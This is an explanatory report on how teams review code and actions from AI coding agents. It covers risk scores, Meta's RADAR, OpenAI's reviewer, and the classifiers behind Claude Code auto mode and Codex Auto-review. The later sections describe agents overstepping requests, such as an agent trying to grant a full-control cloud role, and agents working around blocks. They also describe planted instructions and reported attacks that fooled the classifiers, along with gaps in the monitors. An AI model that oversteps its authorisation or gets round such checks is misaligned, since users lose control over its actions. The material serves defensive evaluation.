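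Code ownership may become a less useful signal as agents write more code. A developer whose agent has changed a file 200 times looks experienced with that file, even if they have never read it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. A risk score based on ownership would instead rank changes from people with little ownership as the ones needing more scrutiny.

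Teams also can't copy another company's cut-off. About 0.2% of the changes in Meta's data caused severe incidents. At Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5% of production commits led to incidents that required a formal report. The companies define incidents differently, so these rates aren't directly comparable. Teams that want to train a score on their own records can use the open-source tool from *DRS-OSS* (2025), which can run on a single graphics processor with 20 GB of memory.

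### Recall at a fixed reading effort

Recall is the share of all faulty changes that a selection includes. Recall at a fixed reading effort is the share included when reviewers have time to read only a set number of lines or for a set number of minutes. Without that limit, a score can look accurate merely because it favors long changes, which contain more faults but also take longer to read.

Suppose a reviewer can read 800 lines today and five changes are waiting. The figures are invented.

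| Change | Lines | Chance of a fault | Chance per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New billing feature | 800 | 40% | 5% |
| Retry logic | 400 | 28% | 7% |
| Database query | 300 | 27% | 9% |
| Permission check | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| Renamed variables | 1,200 | 5% | 0.4% |

On average, 1.2 of the five changes are faulty. If reviewers rank the changes by risk, they read the billing feature first, and it takes up all of the 800 lines they can review. This covers 0.4 faulty changes on average, or 33% of the total. If they rank by risk per line, they read the permission check, query and retry logic first. These also take 800 lines but cover 0.75 faulty changes on average, or 63% of the total.

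Ranking by risk per line is the same as the earlier ranking by value per minute if every fault does equal harm and every line takes equally long to read. If a billing fault would do ten times as much harm as the others, the billing feature should come first instead. Ranking by risk per line also tends to leave large features unread, and these often contain the design decisions most worth a person's judgment. It is also easy to manipulate, because adding 1,000 harmless lines to a risky edit lowers its score. Scoring each part of a change separately would make this harder.

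### Meta's risk scores, from code freezes to automatic approval

Meta used to stop most code changes during periods such as Black Friday, when usage was high and fewer engineers were available. The risk score let it hold back only the riskiest changes. Abreu and colleagues tested the models on about 181,000 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305 had caused severe incidents:

| Riskiest share of changes held back | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
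|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

At the 10% level, the language model catches more than four times as many incidents as choosing at random. But it holds back about 18,000 changes to catch 129 harmful ones, or about one in 140. Like a developer answering permission prompts, a reviewer reading those changes would rarely see a harmful one.

The table shows recall at a fixed share of changes, so the riskiest 10% of changes may well contain more than 10% of the lines. An incident counts as caught if the model would have held back the change, even if a reader would have missed the fault. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. If reviewers found faults at that rate, reading the riskiest 10% of changes would prevent about 16% of incidents.

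A later project at Meta, *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), tried to reduce how much of each change reviewers have to read. It highlighted the two blocks of code to which the language model gave most weight when scoring a change. The researchers tested this on changes that had caused outages, in which experts had marked the responsible lines. The highlighted blocks covered those lines 53.85% of the time and contained 26.28% of the changed lines on average. That coverage is about twice what highlighting the same amount of code at random would achieve. However, a reviewer who read only those blocks would still miss the cause nearly half the time, so the highlights are better used to choose what to read first than to decide what to skip.

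Meta now also uses the scores to decide which changes need no human reader. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), handles changes by agents and other automated tools in several steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as systems covered by financial-reporting law, and tools without a good record. For one type of agent task, that means no incidents and few reverts or rejections in the past 60 days.
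2. The risk score has to fall below a cut-off. Trusted tasks qualify if a change is among the safest 50%, and others only if it is among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the change. It has to classify every part as safe, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automated checks validate the change, which then merges after a delay during which a person can still reject it.

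If a conventional program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, engineers can approve the program once instead of reviewing each edit. The default cut-off for developers' own changes is stricter, and only the safest 5% pass. Those changes can merge before a person reviews them, and if they also pass further checks, they can skip the later review too.

By the time Adams and colleagues published their results in May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. These outcomes remained stable when Meta raised a cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Median review time was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be meant literally because a duration can't fall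 by more than 100%.

RADAR receives the safest changes, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews code better than people do. In data from 2023, before RADAR existed, the half of changes that the best language model rated safest had about an eighth as many incidents as the other half. RADAR's other rules also select for safety, so selection could account for much of the difference between RADAR and human review. The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't merge itself. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. The results do show that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes this way without an obvious rise in incidents.

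### Predicting how much review a change will need

Some researchers predict how much review effort a pull request will take rather than how much damage it might do. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 public repositories. They measured effort by counting reviews and comments, and used details such as size and file types to try to identify the fifth of pull requests that took the most effort.

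On later pull requests, the model scored a demanding one above an ordinary one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 20% with the highest scores included 69% of the demanding ones. But ranking by size alone was right 93% of the time, so most of the model's accuracy came from long changes attracting more discussion. On repositories left out of training, the model's accuracy fell to 83% and that of size alone to 65%. The model missed some small changes that looked simple but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with feedback.

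Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues had less success with the same collection of data in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), though they included pull requests written by humans and tried to predict amounts instead of picking out the top fifth. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Much of the rest probably depends on how busy reviewers are and how each team works. For predicting acceptance, their F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.958, barely above the 0.957 from predicting acceptance every time, because most pull requests in the data were accepted.

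Even an accurate effort prediction is a poor guide to what people should read. Comments measure the attention a change received, so a harmful change that everyone ignored counts as easy. Dao and colleagues suggest quickly rejecting complex agent changes that come without a plan, with exceptions for large changes that are necessary. That could save reviewers a lot of time. Effort predictions are more useful for scheduling, for example to avoid giving one person three demanding reviews on the same afternoon.

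### OpenAI's choice of fewer false alarms

Automated code reviewers can also comment on changes directly. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI describes a reviewer that it trained to find fewer problems in exchange for raising fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this value is positive:

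P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves $100, checking any comment costs $10, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. The reviewer should then comment only if the comment is more than 25% likely to be right. A correct comment about a spelling mistake in somebody's private notes may save less than it costs to check.

OpenAI found that its AI reviewer caught more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, the figure was 46%. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, though authors may also act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one. They don't measure how many faults the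 reviewer missed.

Misses matter most when a team lets changes merge because the automated reviewer found nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and a team can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Flags that are right | Faulty share of unflagged changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More findings | 60 | 45 | 57% | 4.5% |
| Fewer false alarms | 40 | 9 | 82% | 6.3% |

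The second setting is more pleasant for authors, but a lack of comments from it is weaker evidence that a change is safe. Without any reviewer, 10% of the changes would be faulty, so a clean result from either setting lowers the risk by at most about half. A team could use both, posting only the confident comments and privately using the longer list to choose which changes people read. Teams can instruct OpenAI's reviewer to shift the balance in either direction.

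OpenAI warns that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Its reviewer and its coding agent use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on code written by Codex and code written by people, and so far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

### What to leave to tests, models and people

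*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. For code changes, that suggests the following division:

| Check by | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and other fixed programs | Questions with a definite answer, such as whether all 40,000 addresses match | They check only what somebody thought to specify |
| A language model | Likely logic errors, missing tests, and effects on files the author didn't open | It misses faults and raises false alarms |
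| A person | Whether the change is what users want, fits the design and carries an acceptable risk | Time, and knowledge of the code |

Better tests can't replace human review for the last row. Krentsel and colleagues point out that even a mathematical proof shows only that code meets its written requirements under an assumed set of conditions. A proof that a database survives a crash may assume that the disk saves data on command, but some disks don't. Adding AI reviewers doesn't help if they all rely on the same incomplete requirements.

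People still shouldn't have to read every line to answer the questions in the last row. In the address task, tests can compare the old and new records, and a model can search other repositories for programs that use the old column. A person can then spend the review deciding whether customers need more than one address and when it is safe to delete the column. If the model finds the invoicing program, it should show the reviewer the line of code that reads the column, because with only a general warning they would have to repeat the search.

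### When nobody has read the code

The strongest objection to selective reading is that it makes later reviews worse. People who haven't read a module's recent changes take longer to review the next one and are more likely to miss a fault in it, so skipping reviews now raises *c* and lowers *q* later. A risk score calculated for each change separately can't account for this. For example, a team could skip sixty small changes to a payment module because each scored below the cut-off, and end up with nobody who understands the module.

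Before agents, at least the author of a change usually knew the code, but that is no longer certain. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and about a third of all pull requests had no human review. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?*, 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

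People may also be reading the remaining changes less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. This is only indirect evidence that people understand the code less well, because longer changes can contain more routine code that needs no comment, and people can read carefully without commenting. None of these studies tests whether reviewers who skipped earlier changes catch fewer faults in later ones.

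Many code reviews teach people very little. Reading the hundredth removal of unused code doesn't help anyone understand the system, and skipping it leaves time to read a change that would. Adams and colleagues analysed how knowledge spreads through review at Meta and consider the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They warn that the trade-off could become less favourable as RADAR handles more changes.

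This reply works only if people use the time they save to review more instructive changes. At the company that doubled its output, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month before and after the increase, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automation may have prevented a larger backlog, but it doesn't seem to have given people more time for thorough reviews.

A team can reserve some review time for maintaining its understanding of the code. It could track how many lines of each important module have changed since a person last read a substantial change there. Once the total passes a limit, the next substantial change goes to a person, whatever its risk score. The team could also ask a developer to explain how the module works, then check the explanation against the code. At the $10 a minute implied in the earlier example, half an hour of this work costs $300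 in defects that the team could have prevented in that time. The work is therefore best reserved for modules such as payments, where an emergency would be hardest to handle without somebody who knows the code.

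## Automated reviewers that decide what reaches a person

Meta's RADAR chooses which finished changes people read. Other automated reviewers answer permission prompts while the agent is still working. Two of these, auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, were released in spring 2026.

Techzine's *Claude Code gets auto mode to reduce interruptions* reported in March that auto mode was a research preview and that Anthropic advised using it in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans, so a model now handles most of the prompts that many developers used to see. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 unless a setting changes this.

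### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code works through these steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Fixed rules come first. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, and applies the user's own rules for particular actions. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the later steps.
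2. Claude Code allows edits to files inside the project, apart from a few protected ones such as git's internal records. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review these edits through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
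4. If the filter blocks the action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

In the address task, reading the table definitions would pass at the first step, and writing the migration script would pass at the second. Running the script would go to the classifier. The default rules block migrations of live databases, so deleting the old column should fail both checks unless the developer has clearly asked for it.

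The user's request can override many, but not all, of the default blocks. Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It withholds the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look suspicious.

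When Anthropic gave the classifier both kinds of text, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic also withheld the user's messages, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Hiding the results also removes useful evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing evidence. Before a hard reset, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository.

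Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier treats them as reasons to block an action. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can lose such a limit when it shortens a long conversation. A written rule that denies pushes stays in force.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from a user. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the task before the handoff, while it can still compare the task with what the real user said. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the work comes back.

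### Denial, retry and escalation

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested. A safer attempt would grant a role that only allows reading billing records.

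This makes false alarms much less of a problem, because after a mistaken block the agent usually tries again without taking up the developer's time. But the agent may learn little from a block. Auto mode originally returned the reason for each denial, whereas in most sessions since version 2.1.208 the agent sees only "Blocked by classifier", which probably makes a safer alternative harder to find.

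Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after its automated reviewer denies three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the prompted action, the session returns to auto mode. In March, an unattended run ended at this point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's September documentation, the agent instead keeps working without running the blocked action.

This rule sends people the cases where the agent is blocked repeatedly, which aren't necessarily those where review would prevent the most loss. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, nobody gets a prompt. If it blocks a dangerous action and the agent then finds another route, the developer gets only a notification.

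*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a different design that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had begun building. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person in Slack messages. On the invented day with 700 prompts, people would have about 70 to answer. The engineer shelved the project when auto mode came out. Developers who want to decide particular matters themselves can write "ask" rules, which prompt them even in auto mode.

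### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Actions tested | What the figures show | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

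The second stage reviews only what the filter blocked, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but also approved about 11% of the overstepping actions the filter had caught.

On the invented day of 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through one more harmful action. It would therefore be worthwhile if a harmful action does less damage than about 780 false alarms. False alarms use computing and can also interrupt the developer. At ten cents of computing for each retry, 780 false alarms cost only $78, which by itself seems to favour the filter alone. But the filter alone would reach the limit of 20 denials after an average of about 235 actions, compared with 5,000 for both stages, and the developer would be back to answering prompts, which auto mode was meant to avoid.

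Sending a person every action on which the two stages disagree would be a poor use of review time, because the stages disagree too often. There would be about 810 such actions a day, only one of them harmful. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take nearly seven hours, and a person with a 13.6% detection rate would catch the harmful one about one day in seven.

The 17% miss rate is very uncertain because it represents about nine misses out of 52 actions. If the actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% miss rate works out at 3.4 misses, so it is presumably an average over several runs. Three or four misses would fit a true rate of about 2% to 18%. The second stage can't reduce the number of misses, but 52 actions are too few to show how many it typically adds.

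The sample isn't random either. An action entered it only if an employee refused it or somebody flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the fast filter, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

The classifier interpreted vague requests such as "Clean up the PR" too broadly, and it sometimes treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The classifier's default model has since changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added many rules, so the March rates may not describe current versions.

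### Codex Auto-review

In Auto-review, a second Codex agent answers the working agent's requests to act outside its sandbox, such as using the network. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer helps because the working agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle.

In an illustrative snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions would go outside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approves 713 of them and denies seven. After four of those denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. People therefore decide on 0.03% of all actions, compared with 7.2% under manual approval.

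The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were right. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved. That is good evidence that it will rarely interrupt people, but weak evidence that it is safe, because some of those users may have approved by reflex.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's request. It also denied 99.3% of those in which planted instructions led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, but Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. In a third test, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful runs, though it may not have rejected the harmful action itself. These rates aren't directly comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, because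 Anthropic measured the latter on real actions.

If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct and the detection rate were 90%, the 720 requests would include about eight harmful ones, and the reviewer would approve one of them. This estimate is rough because real requests may be easier or harder to judge than synthetic ones.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than auto mode's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does, so it could check who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. But text planted in a file or web page can also reach the reviewer.

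Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the automated reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again. In Claude Code, by contrast, a user can approve a denied action by hand.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. In adversarial tests, people and programs misled it into approving commands. It also isn't designed to catch an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, and it doesn't check for harm inside the sandbox, where a script could corrupt every file in the project folder without needing approval. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI recommends first adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a folder for temporary files, so that those actions no longer need approval.

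### Harm in real sessions

A reviewer can do well in tests without making ordinary sessions safer. Anthropic therefore compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts they came from had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

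At severity 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users chose which mode to work in, and some return to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if auto mode prevented none. Assigning the mode at random would solve this problem, and comparing similar tasks would reduce it.

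The way Anthropic selected sessions could also create a gap between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which ten contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions overall, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally harmful. This could happen if, say, a blocked action made a session more likely to be flagged. A fairer comparison would also check a random sample of all sessions.

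The grading could also favour auto mode. If the classifier allows a force-push because it misreads the user's consent, a similar model may make the same mistake when grading the session and record the harm as something the user requested. This would hide the kind of miss auto mode is most prone to.

One likely bias works in the other direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong.

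Anthropic published the comparison while arguing for its new default, and reported percentages but not the number of sessions. The results are consistent with auto mode reducing serious harm, but they don't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests. The tasks involved deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. Each task included both targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone.

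Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). The classifier did not check 93 of the 253 actions because they were edits inside the project. Among the actions it checked, it allowed 64 of 91 harmful ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 harmless ones (32%).

The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic collected oversteps from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues designed requests whose limits were hard to judge. The simulated environment also made file edits unusually dangerous because it kept the state of its systems in project files, so the agent could remove a stored file by editing a list. In real work, editing a project file usually wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage, though some projects contain files that control live systems.

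Removing stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the miss rate would still be high, at 64%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% with no permission checks, and all of the net gain came from restarting services. When a request's target is unclear, auto mode is therefore a poor substitute for asking the user what they meant.

Automated reviewers can also miss harmful code that runs behind a harmless-looking command. "make clean" normally deletes files that a program can rebuild, but a project's settings can make the same command delete the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which will happen. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A model then judges what changed, what the command read and where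 it tried to connect. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

On a set of tasks that hid harmful behaviour inside project tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that used the same commands. On a broader set, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the ranges don't include results for the version that Anthropic supplies.

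Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks themselves, and the tasks suit Caper's method. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it normally turns off network access. Still, the results suggest that better evidence can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas auto mode's second stage reduces one but increases the other. The same evidence would help human reviewers, since most players in the online game approved a harmless-looking script that sent data to an outside server.

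*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access various defences leave open, found that auto mode's decisions depended on where an instruction appeared. Auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction was in the user's own message. This fits a design that respects what users ask for, but it also means that someone who pastes in a stranger's instructions may unintentionally authorise them.

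Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and suggested improvements. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

In the other test, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions for agents to find. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test shows more about Codex's Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

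### The case for replacing most prompts

Automated review doesn't have to be excellent to improve on the attention most permission prompts get. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped only 13.6%. Many users had already turned off some or all of their prompts, and the classifier gives them a check where they had none. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

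Whether replacing a human reviewer with a classifier reduces total harm also depends on how much more work the agents then do. Suppose the person stops 13.6% of harmful actions and the classifier stops 83%. The person lets through about five times as many, so the replacement reduces total harm unless the agents attempt at least five times as many harmful actions as before. If the person stops 70%, an increase of about 75% in attempted harmful actions would cancel the benefit.

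Prompting people less often can also shift the shortage of review time to code review. Anthropic says that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These users may already have been more productive, but if auto mode caused the increase, their colleagues now have more code to review. The time saved on prompts improves oversight only if people spend some of it reviewing plans, risky releases and finished changes.

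### What people stop seeing

Automated reviewers may share the working agent's mistakes. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model judging another Claude model's actions, and Codex's reviewer comes from the same company as the agent it reviews. If both models assume that a database called "staging" is a disposable test copy, the reviewer won't catch the mistake, but a developer who knows that customers are using the database this week would stop the action.

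Reviewing fewer prompts can also lead people to watch less. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. The Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The classifier doesn't review edits inside the project, so it won't stop an agent that edits the wrong table there, and a person who isn't watching can't interrupt it either.

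The agent may also ask fewer questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarification, unless the user's request or a stored set of instructions calls for it. Along with the routine prompts, the agent could therefore skip a question about closed accounts that only the developer can answer. Teams that use auto mode should tell the agent which matters to ask about.

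These objections apply more to work that affects customers than to a small experiment in a disposable folder. They also don't justify restoring every prompt, because developers would then have less time for the questions where their knowledge of the project matters.

### High-stakes work and limits on access

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Teams can enforce this with "ask" rules for specific commands, such as those that release software or change a live database. They can also use "deny" rules, which apply in every mode, to block actions the agent should never take.

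The engineers Vorwerck interviewed make similar exceptions. The one at Gusto switches to a mode that accepts file edits but leaves other actions for the engineer to check. At Nuro and Garner Health, engineers also review messages before the agent sends them to other people. These are customer stories on Anthropic's website, so they illustrate reasonable ways to use auto mode but don't show how typical users behave.

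The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. He prefers to keep agents from reaching data or tools that could cause serious harm.

Later in August, Willison described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which Rehberger said worked against auto mode 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a typical case of planted instructions, because Claude never followed malicious instructions from the website. The finding is therefore compatible with the Trajectory Labs result, but it shows that a system with a perfect score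 against one kind of attack can still fail against another.

Willison concluded that anyone whose agents might face an attack should run them in a sandbox, with limited network access and without credentials they don't need. This also protects against ordinary mistakes. If the agent in the address task has credentials only for the test database, it can't delete the live column, even if the classifier approves the command and nobody is watching.

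## Testing whether the right decisions are being reviewed

Limits on access reduce the damage an unreviewed mistake can do, but a team still needs to find out whether it is reviewing the right decisions. It can't tell from its review records, because they cover only the decisions that somebody chose to review.

### Errors that never enter the records

Suppose a team's agents make 21,000 changes in a quarter. People review every database script and every application change longer than 50 lines. The team trains a risk score on the reviewers' verdicts and uses it to decide whether any of the other changes need review. The figures are invented, and the team can't see the last column.

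| Kind of change | Changes | Read by a person | Score matches the reader's verdict | Faulty changes the score calls safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database scripts | 200 | 200 | 190 | 2 |
| Application changes over 50 lines | 800 | 800 | 770 | 8 |
| Settings files | 1,000 | 0 | No data | 40 |
| Other small edits | 19,000 | 0 | No data | 10 |

The score matches the readers' judgments on 960 of 1,000 changes, a measured accuracy of 96%. But it rates 60 faulty changes as safe, and 50 of them are in groups that nobody reads. The training records contain no faulty settings changes, so the score was never trained to detect them. The team therefore keeps skipping settings files, and next quarter's records won't contain any faulty settings changes either.

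Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in content moderation and financial auditing.

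Collecting more records of reviewed changes doesn't help. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that selected cases alone can't determine the average loss over all cases without further assumptions. A team might assume that unreviewed changes resemble reviewed ones of the same size and file type. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), adjusting for recorded traits like these fails if the people who chose the cases used unrecorded information. For example, a developer may have read certain changes because a colleague mentioned that the agent had struggled with them.

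Learning to defer has the same weakness. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess the model's or the person's accuracy on unlabelled cases. A team can avoid this problem by choosing some cases for review at random.

### Audit samples and the rule of three

An audit sample is a random sample of items that nobody selected for review, which people examine afterwards to estimate what they missed. If a share *p* of the unreviewed items contain a serious error, the chance that *n* random items contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

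(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n randomly chosen items contain no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 3/n. For 3,000 items, that is about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Whether 0.1% is reassuring depends on the number of items. On the hypothetical day of 10,000 actions, 9,300 never triggered a prompt, and two of those did damage. A random sample of 3,000 from the 9,300 would miss both harmful actions 46% of the time, even though two a day add up to about 500 in a working year.

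The bound also assumes that the auditors recognise every error. If their detection rate is *q*, the bound becomes 3/(n·q). At the 39% rate from *Looks Fine to Me*, 3,000 clean items would only show that the error rate is below about 0.26%. Auditors therefore need more time and better evidence than ordinary reviewers. They also have to finish the difficult items, because dropping the slow ones would bring back selective labels.

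At ten minutes each, 3,000 audits take 500 hours. Sampling more heavily from risky groups takes less time. To examine 300 settings changes through a purely random sample, the team in the table would have to read about 6,000 of its 20,000 unreviewed changes. If it instead sampled 300 settings changes and 300 other edits separately, it would read 600 changes, about a tenth as many.

Suppose the auditors find 12 faults in the settings changes and none in the other edits. That is 12 faults in 600 changes, or 2%, which would mean 400 faults among the 20,000. But settings changes make up half the sample and only 5% of the unreviewed work, so the team has to weight each group by its real share:

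0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.2%, or 40 faults

The sample that takes less review time leaves more doubt about the larger group. If reviewers find no faults in 300 edits, the upper bound on the fault rate is 1%, so the other 19,000 edits could still contain up to 190 faults. The team can accept this if a fault in a small edit does little harm, but otherwise it should sample more small edits.

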